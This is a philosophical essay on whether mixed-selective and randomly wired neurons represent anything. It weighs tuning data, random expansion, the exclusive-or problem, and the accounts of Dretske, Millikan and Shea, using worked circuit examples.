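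Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2023), in *Do retinal neurons also represent somatosensory inputs?*, argue that a unit's responses alone cannot reveal what it represents, however many conditions an experiment includes. Retinal ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain, respond to light at a particular place in the visual field. Pressing on a closed eye also makes a person see spots of light, called phosphenes, which suggests that the cells respond to pressure as well. If researchers recorded from the cells while pressing on the eye, the hypothesis that they represent both light and touch would predict the data better than the hypothesis that they represent only light. Yet neuroscientists regard the idea that these cells represent touch as absurd. Similarly, alcohol affects the activity of the balance system in the inner ear, but nobody thinks that this system represents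 how much a person has been drinking.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein conclude that no amount of neuronal data is enough by itself to decide between two hypotheses about representation. They think neuroscientists are guided instead by beliefs about function, such as the belief that the eye is adapted for vision and that its response to pressure is therefore a side effect.

They also imagine a neuron in the visual cortex that responds only to long, rope-like shapes. One neuroscientist thinks such neurons help the animal avoid danger, so she says the neuron represents snakes and is in error when it fires at a garden hose. Another thinks the visual cortex serves to register the scene accurately, so he says the neuron represents elongated objects and responds correctly to the hose. More recordings won't settle this disagreement, because each neuroscientist can treat any responses that don't fit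 their view as errors.

A retinal cell that responds to both light and pressure is mixed-selective by the definitions in the background section, yet scientists take it to represent only light. So mixed tuning does not imply mixed content. Likewise, the tuning data can't rule out that the prefrontal cell represents only the picture, and that the rule's influence is a side effect like the phosphenes that pressure on the eye produces.

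Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein also argue against relying only on how the rest of a system uses a unit's activity. In the retinal case, use might seem to be enough without a theory of function. Pressing the eye makes a person see light, not feel a touch in the visual field, so the rest of the visual system evidently treats the activity as a sign of light whatever caused it. Their counterexample is an imagined sea creature whose receptors respond to both light and touch, and which moves in the direction of whichever receptor is active. Its behaviour is the same for both causes, so how it uses the activity doesn't show which one the receptors represent. There would be a reason to call them light receptors if its ancestors' food tended to lie near well-lit places and moving towards a touch brought no similar benefit.

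That is a reason to prefer one content to another, but a much weaker reason to think the receptors represent anything, because they may be relays that evolved for a purpose, like the Venus flytrap's trigger. An appeal to evolution is also hard to make for the prefrontal cell, because no monkey's ancestors had to switch between an associative task and a matching task. If the cell has the function of responding to that combination, the function must come from learning or from what the cell contributes now. Hacohen (2022), in *What Are Neural Representations?*, defends the second option. He thinks that to represent something is to have the function of tracking it, and he follows the philosopher Robert Cummins in taking a part's function to be what it contributes to some capacity of the larger system. On that view, the cell could have such a function even though the laboratory task is unnatural,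 but a researcher would still have to identify the capacity and the cell's contribution to it.

Elber-Dorozko does not want neuroscientists to stop using the word "representation" in the meantime. She and Devin Gouvêa argue in *‘Neuronal representation’ is not a defective concept* that the term is ambiguous because nobody yet knows what form a successful explanation of perception or memory will take. Researchers therefore can't rule out many kinds of neural property in advance, and shouldn't drop a line of research because Ramsey would not count mere causal detectors as representations. This is a sensible defence of investigating odd combinations, but not an argument that any particular unit is a representation. A reader who commented on their essay objected that no number of firing-rate correlations will ever establish what something is about.

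### Is an edge detector any better off?

Tuning data alone give no more reason to call an edge detector a representation than to call a mixed-selective unit one. Arguably, the only difference is that English has a short word for edges, so people notice the gap in the evidence when a unit responds to a strange combination but overlook it when the unit responds to something familiar.

The distinction between pure and mixed patterns partly supports this view because it depends on the chosen variables, as with the neuron that responds to praise. A unit that is on when exactly one of two conditions holds, say picture A and the associative rule, is mixed relative to picture and rule. But someone could also describe the same four trials by the picture and whether exactly one of the two conditions holds. The unit is then pure, and a unit that follows the rule is mixed. With three variables, this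 kind of relabelling can make 64 of the 248 mixed patterns pure. These are all the mixed patterns in which the unit is on for exactly half the combinations.

Cells in the visual cortex are also less purely visual than their reputation suggests. In *Ubiquitous Neocortical Decoding of Tactile Input Patterns*, Enander, Spanne and colleagues (2019) delivered patterns of electrical stimulation to one digit of an anaesthetised rat's forepaw. They could distinguish the patterns using the activity of neurons in every cortical area they recorded from, including the primary visual cortex. A cell labelled an "edge detector" may therefore also depend on things nobody has tested.

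A unit can also be neatly tuned to a condition with a familiar name, such as location, and have no spatial job at all. *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* describes a simulation in which an agent moved around a virtual room and networks built to recognise objects processed what it saw. Some units met standard criteria for place cells, which respond when an animal is in a certain location, and others met the criteria for cells that respond to head direction or nearby walls. Such units appeared even in untrained networks with random weights. When the researchers removed the units with the strongest spatial tuning, they could still decode the agent's position from the rest.

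The study's reviewers reasonably objected that its conclusions about brains went too far. One noted that the place-like units were more weakly tuned than real place cells, and that most of the tuned units also depended on which way the agent was facing. Another pointed out that several of the spatial cell types in rodents persist in the dark, which a purely visual network can't explain. The authors replied that they were offering a null model against which claims about special cells should be tested, not a model of the brain. That baseline is useful, but the case for place cells doesn't rest on tuning alone. Pohl and colleagues cite an experiment in which stimulating cells tuned to a rewarded location made animals behave as though they were there.

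There is also a good argument that a unit responding to an arbitrary combination has a weaker claim to be a representation than an edge detector does. Edges in an image usually mark the boundaries of objects, which animals need to find. This suggests an obvious hypothesis about how later stages might use an edge signal and why evolution or learning would favour one. A random combination suggests no such hypothesis. Describing a unit as an edge detector also predicts its responses to untested scenes, and the prediction is supported if the unit keeps its preference across thousands of unfamiliar images. A bare list of the conditions in which a unit was on predicts nothing about the effect of a new variable. Adding a fourth two-valued variable to the earlier three creates eight new conditions, and any pattern over the original eight is compatible with all 256 possible patterns over the new ones.

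These advantages are real, but they only make it more likely that something uses the edge detector's activity as a sign of an edge. They also come mostly from facts about the world and the animal, and a combination can have them too. The combination of picture A and the associative rule is awkward to describe, but the monkey had to recognise it to choose the right eye movement, because picture A indicated which way to look only under that rule. A unit with random weights might respond to the same combination, but only by chance, and most such units would respond to combinations that don't matter to anyone.

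## When mixing is a computational resource

A unit with random weights can be useful whatever combination of inputs it responds to. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt relied on this in the late 1950s, when he designed the perceptron, an early machine that learned to classify simple images. Its sensory units responded to light and sent signals to a layer of "association units" through connections that Rosenblatt set at random. Each association unit added up its inputs and switched on if the total passed a threshold. Learning changed only the connections from the association units to the units that gave the machine's answer.

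The association units were mixed-selective, since each responded to a random combination of points of light, and Rosenblatt did not have to choose or even know the combinations. In this technique, now called random expansion, inputs pass through many units with random weights and a nonlinearity, and a linear readout can then separate patterns that it could not separate from the inputs directly.

### The exclusive-or case

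The smallest problem that shows the benefit is exclusive or, in which a readout should fire when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the inputs *a* and *b*, each either 0 or 1. A linear readout gives them weights *v* and *w* and fires if the total exceeds a threshold *t*. It has to meet four requirements:

- With both inputs off, it stays silent, so 0 ≤ *t*.
- With only *a* on, it fires, so *v* > *t*.
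- With only *b* on, it fires, so *w* > *t*.
- With both on, it stays silent, so *v* + *w* ≤ *t*.

The second and third requirements give *v* + *w* > 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *v* + *w* must exceed *t*. This contradicts the fourth requirement, so no choice of weights works. Geometrically, the four conditions are the corners of a square, and no straight line separates one diagonal pair from the other.

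Now add a unit *c* that fires only when both inputs are on, and let the readout compute *a* + *b* − 2*c*.

| *a* | *b* | *c* | *a* + *b* − 2*c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.5 solves the problem. Apart from its resting rate, *c* has the same tuning as the nonlinear neuron in the background table. It lifts one corner out of the plane, so a flat boundary can separate the two pairs. There are 16 ways to divide four conditions into "fire" and "stay silent". A linear readout can produce 14 of them from *a* and *b* alone, and all 16 with *c* as well.

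Random weights can produce a unit like *c* without any design. Suppose a unit adds *a* and *b* with random weights, each equally likely to be positive or negative, and replaces negative totals with zero. If both weights are positive, the unit is additive and contributes nothing new, and if both are negative, it is always silent. If the signs differ, its response is nonlinear, and a readout can combine it with *a* and *b* to solve exclusive or. So half of all random units help, though none would if negative totals were left unchanged. A layer of ten will lack a helpful unit only about once in a thousand draws.

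The benefit of mixing grows with the number of variables. With three two-valued variables, as in the earlier count, a weighted sum and a threshold can produce only 104 of the 256 possible patterns. Adding a large enough random layer between the variables and the readout normally lets one readout produce any of the 256. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) argue that mixing in neurons lets a linear readout generate a huge number of responses, whereas a population of highly specialised cells rules out many responses that depend on several variables at once.

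### What a readout could get from prefrontal cells

The same three researchers, with several colleagues, had already looked for this benefit in recordings from two monkeys. In each trial, the monkey had to remember two different objects from a set of four, and their order. In the recognition task, it then saw a test sequence and released a bar if the sequence matched. In the recall task, it saw three objects and had to look at the two it remembered, in the right order. The tasks alternated in blocks of 100 to 150 trials. With 12 possible sequences and two tasks, there were 24 conditions. The group analysed 237 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex.

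They first tested how much information remained when no cell was selective in the ordinary sense. A cell normally counts as selective for the task if its average firing rate differs between recognition and recall. The group added noise that equalised these averages but preserved the differences between individual conditions, so a cell could still fire more during recognition for some pairs of objects and less for others. A decoder that combined the cells could not tell the two tasks apart at the start of a trial, but its accuracy rose above chance as the monkey had more objects to remember, and rose further with more cells. The identities of the two objects also remained decodable when the group removed selectivity for them in the same way.

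The group then estimated the dimensionality of the activity, meaning the number of axes needed to locate the points for all the conditions. Noise makes this hard to measure directly, because it scatters the points in every direction. They therefore estimated how many ways of dividing the conditions a linear readout could reproduce on trials that it had not learned from. If *N* is that number, the dimensionality is log₂ *N*, so each added dimension doubles the number of readable divisions. (In the exclusive-or case with *c*, the formula gives log₂ 16 = 4. This is one more than the three dimensions of the tetrahedron because the readout's threshold acts as an extra axis.)

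Twenty-four conditions allow 2²⁴, or nearly 16.8 million, two-way divisions. As the group included more cells, the estimated number of dimensions levelled off near the maximum of 24. Simulated cells with pure selectivity and the same amount of noise gave fewer than 8 dimensions, which corresponds to fewer than 256 readable divisions.

To study populations larger than 237 cells, the group constructed additional cells by relabelling the objects. For example, they treated one cell's responses to objects A, B, C and D as another cell's responses to B, D, A and C. They checked that this did not introduce artificial dimensions. The method does assume that the brain contains cells like these, which is close to assuming that the mixing favours no particular object. High dimensionality could also arise from cells that each respond to a single condition, but the group ruled this out because the recorded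 cells tended to respond in many conditions and the most selective ones contributed little to the result.

If the monkeys needed these extra dimensions, there should be fewer of them on error trials. The group could test this only in the recall task, which has 12 conditions, and in the 121 cells with enough error trials. Dimensionality was close to 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. Yet a decoder could identify both objects as well on error trials as on correct ones, so the monkeys had apparently not forgotten them. The difference in dimensionality remained when the group subtracted the additive part of each cell's response, but almost disappeared when they subtracted the nonlinear part.

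A similar result comes from mice that had to combine two cues to decide which way to turn. According to *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, cells in the retrosplenial cortex, a region involved in navigation, carried 86% less information about the exclusive-or combination of the cues on error trials than on correct trials with the same cues. The drop was smaller in the primary visual cortex.

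Both comparisons are correlational. The monkey researchers point out that nonlinear mixing is especially sensitive to influences that an experiment does not control. A lapse of attention might therefore disturb the mixing and also cause the error in some other way. The benefit of mixing depends on downstream cells being roughly linear, but neurons can perform some nonlinear operations in their dendrites, the branches that receive their inputs, so a single cell might compute exclusive-or on its own.

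### Separating conditions and generalising across them

High dimensionality can limit generalization. If four cells each fire for just one combination of picture and rule, a linear readout of them can produce all 16 divisions. But if the readout learns to tell picture A from picture B while only one rule is in force, it will put its weights on the two cells that fire under that rule. When the rule changes, those two cells stop firing, and the readout has learned no weights for the two that now fire. With one pure picture cell and one pure rule cell, the readout would put all its weight on the picture cell and keep working under the new rule, but it could produce only 14 of the 16 divisions.

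Additive mixing can preserve some of this ability to generalise. *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* builds on that idea by hypothesising that linear mixed cells help a population generalise across social situations.

In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) followed this trade-off as two macaques learned an exclusive-or rule. On each trial, the monkeys saw a colour (blue or green) and then a shape (a square or a diamond). They received a reward when blue was paired with a square or green with a diamond, but not for the other two combinations. They only had to keep their gaze fixed, but as they learned, they increasingly broke off the unrewarded trials early. The researchers recorded 376 prefrontal neurons, starting from the first session.

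The researchers compared the recordings with two models. In the random model, each cell's sensitivities to colour, to shape and to their combination are drawn independently at random. In the minimal model, cells are strongly sensitive only to the combination. Both models can solve the task. But when the researchers trained a decoder to detect the rewarded combinations on blue trials and tested it on green ones, it performed at chance in the random model and as well as possible in the minimal one.

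The monkeys' cells began close to the random model and moved towards the minimal one. By the last stage of learning, decoding had become worse for colour, shape and the shape's width, which never affected the reward, but not for the exclusive-or combination. The eight stimuli (two colours, two shapes, two widths) can be split into equal halves in 35 ways, and a decoder's average accuracy over these splits also fell. When new stimuli followed the same rule, the responses to them came to line up with the responses to the old ones.

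A cell in the minimal model has nonlinear mixed selectivity for colour and shape, yet it tracks exactly what predicts the reward. Nonlinear mixing is therefore poor evidence that a cell belongs to a random expansion. The findings may also explain why the monkeys in the sequence-memory task still had high-dimensional activity after long training. Both objects, their order and the current task all affected what those monkeys had to do, so there was less information to discard.

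An expansion can also preserve some generalisation. *Network architecture underlying maximal separation of neuronal representations* applies a theoretical model to the locust's sense of smell, in which about 800 cells feed some 50,000 others. With realistic settings, the expansion makes similar input patterns more similar and dissimilar ones more different. The firing threshold of the receiving cells sets the boundary between these two effects.

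### How random real mixing is

The amount of mixing in a network is weak evidence of how it came to be wired. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* describes a reservoir network, a recurrent network in which training adjusts only the readout, not the internal connections. Across 30 simulations, an average of 99.9% of its 1,000 units showed mixed selectivity. Sharp tuning is no better as evidence. Pehlevan and Sompolinsky (2014), in *Selectivity and Sparseness in Randomly Connected Balanced Networks*, show that a randomly connected network can have highly selective cells if its excitation and inhibition are balanced and its inputs are selective.

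A better test is to compare the whole distribution of responses with what random wiring would produce. In *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014) did this for prefrontal cells in monkeys that had to remember two pictures in order. Models with fixed random inputs only partly explained the mixing. The researchers reproduced the pattern by rewiring a random network with a rule based on Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between cells that are active together. This is evidence that learning shapes the mixture, although the match can't show that the brain uses the same rule.

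Another approach is to look for groups of cells with similar responses. Kaufman and colleagues call mixed selectivity categorical if cells fall into such groups and category-free if they don't. Grouping limits how many dimensions an expansion can add, because a group of cells with identical responses would contribute no more than a single cell.

In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) report the largest search for such groups so far. They analysed 13,733 neurons from 43 regions of the mouse cortex, which a consortium of laboratories had recorded while mice turned a wheel to move an image to the centre of a screen. For each neuron, they estimated how strongly its activity depended on eight variables, including the side on which the image appeared, the mouse's choice and its whisker movements. They then checked whether the neurons in each region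 formed tighter groups than simulated neurons drawn from a single bell-shaped distribution with the same averages and correlations.

Only three regions passed this test, and all were primary sensory areas, one each for vision, hearing and touch. The study appeared in *Nature* in July 2026, according to SciTechDaily's *A Massive Study Reveals the Brain Is Far More Flexible*, which quotes Stefano Fusi, a senior author, as calling specialised neurons "the exceptions".

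But a region without groups may still be far from random. The artificial neurons kept the correlations of the real ones, so a region in which sensitivity to the image's side nearly always came with sensitivity to the choice could count as ungrouped. Groups reappeared when Posani and colleagues pooled neurons from across the cortex. A press release from the Zuckerman Institute, *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, adds that a neuron's responses can be used to identify, with surprising accuracy, which part of the cortex it belongs to. The eight variables also accounted for only about 16% of the variation in a typical neuron's activity, so there may be groups based on something nobody measured.

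High dimensionality can't settle the matter either. A linear readout's ability to divide the conditions was above 90% of its maximum in every region, including the sensory regions that had groups. Neuroscientists also define dimensionality in several ways, according to an essay in The Transmitter, so the same activity can be high-dimensional by one definition and low-dimensional by another. Posani and colleagues found that a second measure, based on how evenly activity varies in different directions, rises from sensory to cognitive regions. Recordings from six cortical areas of monkeys sorting colours and motions showed the opposite trend, with dimensionality falling as activity became more categorical.

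Some cells that seem to mix variables at random may track a quantity the experimenter has not considered. *Evaluating theories of neural information integration during visual search* contrasts category-free mixing with the view that cells respond to variables that help with the decision, such as the expected value of an action.

But there is a practical reason to expect some randomness. In The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, the neurobiologist Anne Churchland, who helped produce the mouse recordings, says that a brain is easier to organise if its connections don't have to reach precise targets. On present evidence, real mixing probably falls somewhere between fully random and built cell by cell for a purpose, and how random it is varies with region and training.

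### Redrawing the weights

The case against calling random units representations rests on how easily other random units could replace them. Suppose a network has a large random layer and a trained readout. If we redrew all the random weights, so that each unit responded to a different combination, and then retrained the readout, performance should be about the same. This is a thought experiment, but the exclusive-or problem is small enough to work through exactly. Each row below describes a different unit in the place of *c*. The four responses are for the conditions 00, 01, 10 and 11, where the first digit is *a* and the second is *b*.

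| Unit | Its four responses | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| *c* (fires when both are on) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | *a* + *b* − 2*c* |
| *d* (fires for *a*, less if *b* is also on) | 0, 0, 2, 1 | −3*a* + *b* + 2*d* |
| *e* (fires for *b* alone) | 0, 1, 0, 0 | *a* − *b* + 2*e* |

All three readouts give 0, 1, 1 and 0. Any other unit that fails the earlier test for additivity would also work. Its response equals a constant, plus a multiple of *a*, plus a multiple of *b*, plus a nonzero multiple of *c*. The readout can cancel the first three terms with its threshold and its weights on *a* and *b*, leaving only the multiple of *c*.

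The network succeeds at the task because the unit is nonlinear and the readout can learn suitable weights. The unit doesn't have to single out "both inputs on", since *d* responds more strongly to *a* alone and *e* is silent when both are on, yet either one serves as well as *c*. A large layer succeeds because its units are numerous and diverse enough. Neither explanation involves what any unit is about. On Ramsey's standard, a state's content must be relevant to how the system uses the state, and here a content for each unit seems irrelevant to that use.

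The monkey study is a real example of the other half of the argument, in which the layer stays the same and the task changes. The researchers trained a simulated neuron to perform a new, made-up task using the recorded prefrontal activity. They concluded that a linear readout could perform any two-choice task over their 24 conditions. If a cell's activity would be equally useful for millions of tasks, its usefulness for one of them is little reason to assign it content from that task.

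However, the argument covers only units whose particular tuning doesn't matter. If we replaced the cells in Wójcik and colleagues' minimal model with random ones and retrained the readout, the model would still solve the task for the original stimuli. But a readout trained on blue trials would no longer work on green ones. So the original model succeeds partly because its cells respond only to the rewarded combinations.

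### Once the readout is trained

The obvious reply is that a readout depends on the particular units it learned from. Suppose a readout has learned the weights for *c*, and *d* then replaces *c* without retraining. The totals become 0, 1, −3 and 0, so the readout fails to fire when only *a* is on. If *e* replaces *c* instead, the totals are 0, −1, 1 and 2, and the readout is wrong in two of the four conditions. This readout therefore depends heavily on *c* firing only when both inputs are on.

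A representation can also be replaceable. A navy could redraw its signal book, retrain its crews and communicate as well as before, and the old flags would still have been signals. The redrawing argument therefore cannot rely on replaceability alone. But a new signal book assigns new flags to the same messages, whereas redrawing a random layer also changes the conditions to which its units respond, so *d* is not a new vehicle for the content "both inputs are on". If the units do have contents, the readout works equally well with different contents.

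The reply is weaker for individual units in a large layer. When thousands of units each contribute a little to the total, changing one usually doesn't affect whether the readout fires. The readout still depends on the layer as a whole, which might be a reason to look for content in the population rather than in single units.

Even in the small network, the reply establishes only that the unit's tuning makes a causal difference. The length of a firing pin makes a difference too, and a pin from another gun may be too short to work, but that doesn't make the pin a representation. The history of the trained readout's weight of −2 is more promising. Training produced that weight because *c* was on in exactly the condition in which *a* + *b* was too high. The link between *c* and that condition therefore helps to explain why the readout gives *c* that weight, whereas before training it explained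 nothing about the readout. A defender of content can say that the readout uses *c* as a sign that both inputs are on, but a sceptic can say that *c* corrects an arithmetical total, and that the same description fits *d*, for which it is much harder to find a natural content.

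## Whether anything downstream uses the unit

Training gave the exclusive-or readout a weight of −2 on *c* because of when *c* was on. Many philosophers and neuroscientists think that a state that merely covaries with a condition becomes a representation of that condition when a later process uses the state in something like this way. They mean different things by "use", and some require much more than others. A random unit with a trained readout is a good test of these views because the unit's tuning arose by chance and only the readout's weights were learned.

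### Information, usability and use

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, compare how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation. They distinguish four things that can be true of an internal state:

- It carries information, meaning that it depends statistically on something else.
- The information is useful, meaning that it bears on the system's goals. A rat looking for food in a maze can use information about its location, but usually not about the texture of the walls.
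- The format is usable, meaning that later processes could extract the information. The retina's output contains information about which object is in view, but it takes a lot of further processing to get it out.
- The system actually uses the state, meaning that the state has a causal effect on later processes.

The group then describes three levels at which researchers think about representation. At Level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. At Level 2, the information must also be useful, in a usable format, or both. At Level 3, the state must make a difference downstream.

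Baker and colleagues say that no level is more correct than another, since each suits different research. That is fair as a description of science, but the levels are not equally good answers to Ramsey's challenge. Level 1 requires only a weak correlation, so it is even more permissive than the receptor notion he rejects.

Unit *c* reaches Level 1 once it is wired up. It reaches Level 2 almost as easily, because its activity would help with exclusive or and a linear readout could use it. It reaches both levels before any readout has given it a nonzero weight, since only Level 3 requires anything to have happened downstream.

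There is still a reason to keep Level 2. Baker and colleagues describe someone who has memorised a phrase in a foreign language without knowing what it means. The phrase has little effect on how the person responds to speakers of the language until they learn more of it, so an account that considers only present effects leaves it out. An untrained random layer has also yet to be used, but *c* has no existing meaning to learn, unlike the phrase, which already means something to other people.

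In *What are representations for?*, Cao (2022) draws a related distinction between two notions of representation. One, which she associates with neuroscientists, covers patterns of neural activity that researchers identify by their covariation with some variable. The other, which she associates with philosophers and psychologists, covers anything that plays a certain functional role, such as carrying information for a user. Training can make *c*, which at first fits only the covariation notion, a candidate for the functional one. Cao is more sympathetic to neuroscientists than Ramsey is, and Ward counts her, for *Putting Representations to Use* (also 2022), among those who find Ramsey's dismissal of receptors too quick. But she too accepts that scientists sometimes say "representation" when they only mean a causal intermediary.

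### One unit, three readouts

A unit's causal effect downstream is easy to define in a small circuit, but it is a poor guide to whether anything downstream uses the unit. Suppose *c*, which is on only when inputs *a* and *b* are both on, feeds three readouts, each with a threshold of 0.5.

- The exclusive-or readout computes *a* + *b* − 2*c* and should fire when exactly one input is on.
- The "either" readout computes *a* + *b* + *c* and should fire when at least one input is on.
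- The *a*-readout computes *a* alone, with a weight of 0 on *c*, and should fire when *a* is on.

All three are always right when the circuit is intact. The table gives the share of trials on which each is wrong after an experimenter interferes with *c*, assuming the four input conditions are equally common. "Shuffled" means *c* is still on for a quarter of trials, but these are chosen at random.

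| Readout | Weight on *c* | *c* removed | *c* held on | *c* shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | −2 | 25% | 50% | 31% |
| Either | +1 | 0% | 25% | 6% |
| *a*-readout | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without *c*, the exclusive-or readout has a total of 2 when both inputs are on, so it fires when it should stay silent. The "either" readout's total in that condition drops from 3 to 2, which is still far above the threshold. So *c* affects this readout's total but not whether it fires. The *a*-readout doesn't change, although a decoder could still recover the same information from *c*.

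Whether the "either" readout uses *c* depends on where one looks for the effect. Baker and colleagues note that some researchers look for an effect on behaviour, while others accept an effect on another part of the system. They give the example of prefrontal activity that keeps something in working memory that the animal never needs. The "either" readout makes no use of *c* by the behavioural standard and a little by the internal one.

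But a unit can have a large effect on behaviour without covarying with anything. For example, a unit *k* might be on in every condition, while a readout computes *a* + *b* − 1.5*k* and fires if the total is above 0. *k* then works like a fixed threshold, and the readout fires only when both inputs are on. If an experimenter removes *k*, the readout also fires when just one input is on, and is wrong on half of all trials. That is twice the damage that removing *c* did to the exclusive-or readout. Yet because *k* never varies, it covaries with nothing and carries no information, even by the standard of Level 1.

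Shuffling separates the two cases because it makes no difference to *k*, which is always on, but ruins the exclusive-or readout, which relies on *c* being on in the right condition. So removal tests whether a system depends on a unit's presence, while shuffling tests whether it depends on the unit's covariation with the condition. Only the second kind of dependence could plausibly let the system use the unit as a sign of something.

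### Recruitment because of what a unit indicates

Fred Dretske's standard for representation, mentioned earlier in connection with the firing pin, requires the covariation to explain why the unit has its effects. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, illustrates the idea with an animal whose internal state correlates with whether a peanut is on the left or the right. The animal learns from rewards to reach left or right depending on that state. The correlation helped create the connection between the state and the reaching, and Dretske calls it a "structuring cause" of the behaviour that follows.

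The exclusive-or readout can acquire its weight on *c* in this way. Suppose it starts with weights of 1 on *a*, 1 on *b* and 0 on *c*, and a fixed threshold of 0.5. After each error, a simple learning rule adds 1 to the weight of every input that was on if the readout should have fired, and subtracts 1 if it should have stayed silent.

1. Both inputs are on. The total is 2, so the readout fires wrongly. The weights fall to 0, 0 and −1.
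2. Only *a* is on, and then only *b*. The readout wrongly stays silent each time, so the weights on *a* and *b* return to 1.
3. Both inputs are on again. The total is 1, which is still too high, and the weights fall to 0, 0 and −2.
4. Only *a* is on, and then only *b*. The weights on *a* and *b* return to 1, and the readout makes no more errors.

The weights on *a* and *b* fell and rose again because each input was on in conditions that called for opposite responses. The weight on *c* only fell, because *c* was on only when *a* and *b* were both on. This covariation explains why *c* now inhibits the readout.

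So recruitment at the readout seems to be enough for Dretske, provided the readout controls behaviour. It doesn't matter that the tuning of *c* arose by chance, because Dretske's account starts from an indicator that already exists, and a random unit is one. Shea reports that Dretske denies that content explains behaviour when the indicator was recruited by natural selection rather than learning, but that doesn't matter here either.

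Dretske's recipe fits other random units less well. Unit *d* from the redrawing argument is on when *a* is on, but less strongly if *b* is on too. If the learning rule changed weights in proportion to activity, the weight on *d* would rise after some errors and fall after others. Its final value would reflect a balance between two conditions, so learning would not have recruited *d* for indicating any single thing. In a layer of thousands of units, the weight on each also depends on what the others contribute. Shea observes that Dretske's recipe applies straightforwardly only where one state comes to drive behaviour because of the information it carries.

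Ramsey rejects Dretske's proposal. He thinks that even after learning has recruited an indicator, calling it a representation explains nothing more than calling it a causal mediator. The firing pin is again the counterexample. A gunmaker installs the pin because it depends on the trigger, just as learning gave *c* its weight because of when *c* was on. Under the shuffling test, the pin would strike at random moments and the gun would be useless, so covariation can matter even in a mere relay.

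Ramsey's rebuttal of Dretske mostly holds, although someone defending Dretske could object that the gunmaker understood what the pin depends on, whereas the correlation led to the circuit part's recruitment without anyone understanding it. That difference is real, but it concerns how the two parts came to be where they are, and Ramsey asks what they do once they are there. Recruitment shows that learning exploited a dependence, but a further argument is needed to show that learning installed a representation.

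### Consumers

Ruth Millikan looks for that further argument in how a representation is used. As Ward summarises the idea, a representation passes from a producer to a consumer and enables the consumer to fulfil its proper function, roughly the job that selection has preserved it for doing. For example, a dancing honeybee is a producer, and the bees that fly off to find nectar are consumers. On this approach, the relevant fact about *c* is that both inputs must be on for the exclusive-or readout to do its job when *c* is on.

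This gives *c* a clear content without requiring an inner reader who understands signals. But if the producer must also have the function of supplying the consumer, a random unit is a poor candidate, because nothing shaped it to do so.

Unlike *c*, the honeybee dance also has a function that extends to new cases. Shea credits Millikan with observing that a dance at an angle no bee has used before would still have the function of sending the others in the matching direction. This is because evolution selected the whole rule relating angle to direction. A random unit also responds to new inputs, but its past usefulness gives no reason to expect those responses to be right.

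Not every receiver is a consumer. Whenever the heart pumps, the blood carries nutrients round the body, but Ward thinks it would be wrong to say that the heart tells the blood to do so. We therefore need an account of what makes a receiver a consumer. Baker and colleagues give a minimal one, on which the user is whatever takes the state as input and performs the task in question. The exclusive-or readout easily qualifies. A cartridge may qualify too, in which case requiring a consumer would not rule out the firing pin.

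### Correlations that explain success

Shea (2014), in *Neural Signalling of Probabilistic Vectors*, points out that any brain state carries information about many things. For example, when a monkey judges which way a cloud of dots is moving, activity in a parietal area carries information about the motion, but also about the pattern of light on the retina, the light between the screen and the animal, activity in other brain areas and the upcoming eye movement. Shea argues that only the information the brain relies on to get the animal its rewards is content.

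His 2018 book generalises this into an account with two parts. One is a task function, an outcome that a system produces robustly across different inputs and circumstances, and that evolution, learning or the system's own survival has stabilised. The other is exploitable correlational information. A state F carries correlational information about a condition G if the probability of G given F differs from its overall probability. The correlation is exploitable if, within some region, F consistently raises (or consistently lowers) the probability of G for a single underlying reason.

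Shea gives an example of a correlation that fails this last test. Suppose a certain shade of green on meat is a sign of harmful bacteria, and the same shade on leaves happens to be a sign of a toxin. Someone who avoided green leaves after getting ill from green meat would be right only by luck.

For *c*, the correlation is as good as it could be. Both inputs are on in only a quarter of all trials, but they are on in every trial in which *c* is on. The correlation also has a single reason, the unit's weights. These were random when the network was built, but exploitability requires only that they have stayed the same since, and they have.

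An imaginary robot containing the circuit gives *c* a task function to serve. The robot learns from experience when to enter a charging bay. Inputs *a* and *b* respond to two lamps, and the bay has power only when exactly one lamp is lit. The robot can reach the bay from many starting points, and it enters when the exclusive-or readout fires. For Shea, *c* represents a condition if its correlation with that condition plays an "unmediated" role in explaining how the robot manages to recharge. A role is mediated if the explanation also depends on a further correlation between that condition and something else.

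Shea also offers a fallible test for which correlation is important. Strengthening that correlation should improve performance the most, and weakening it should harm performance the most. Suppose *c* fails to come on in a tenth of the trials with both lamps lit. The robot then enters a dead bay in 2.5% of all trials, and repairing the correlation between *c* and "both lamps lit" brings this to zero. But *c* also correlates with *a*, since *a* is always on when *c* is. If an engineer perfected that correlation instead, so that *c* was on whenever *a* was, the robot would wrongly stay outside whenever only the first lamp was lit, which is 25% of trials. So "both lamps lit" is a better candidate than "the first lamp is lit".

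The combination may still not be quite the right content. Two lit lamps matter to the robot only because they go with a dead bay, so the unit's correlation with the lamps may explain the robot's success only through its correlation with the dead bay. Shea reasons this way about the frog's fly-catching cells. They respond to little black things, but that response helps frogs only because little black things are often food, so he favours a content involving food. By the same reasoning, the prefrontal cell that fires for picture A under the associative rule might represent where the reward is rather than the combination of picture and rule. Shea accepts that some indeterminacy will remain wherever two correlations explain success equally well.

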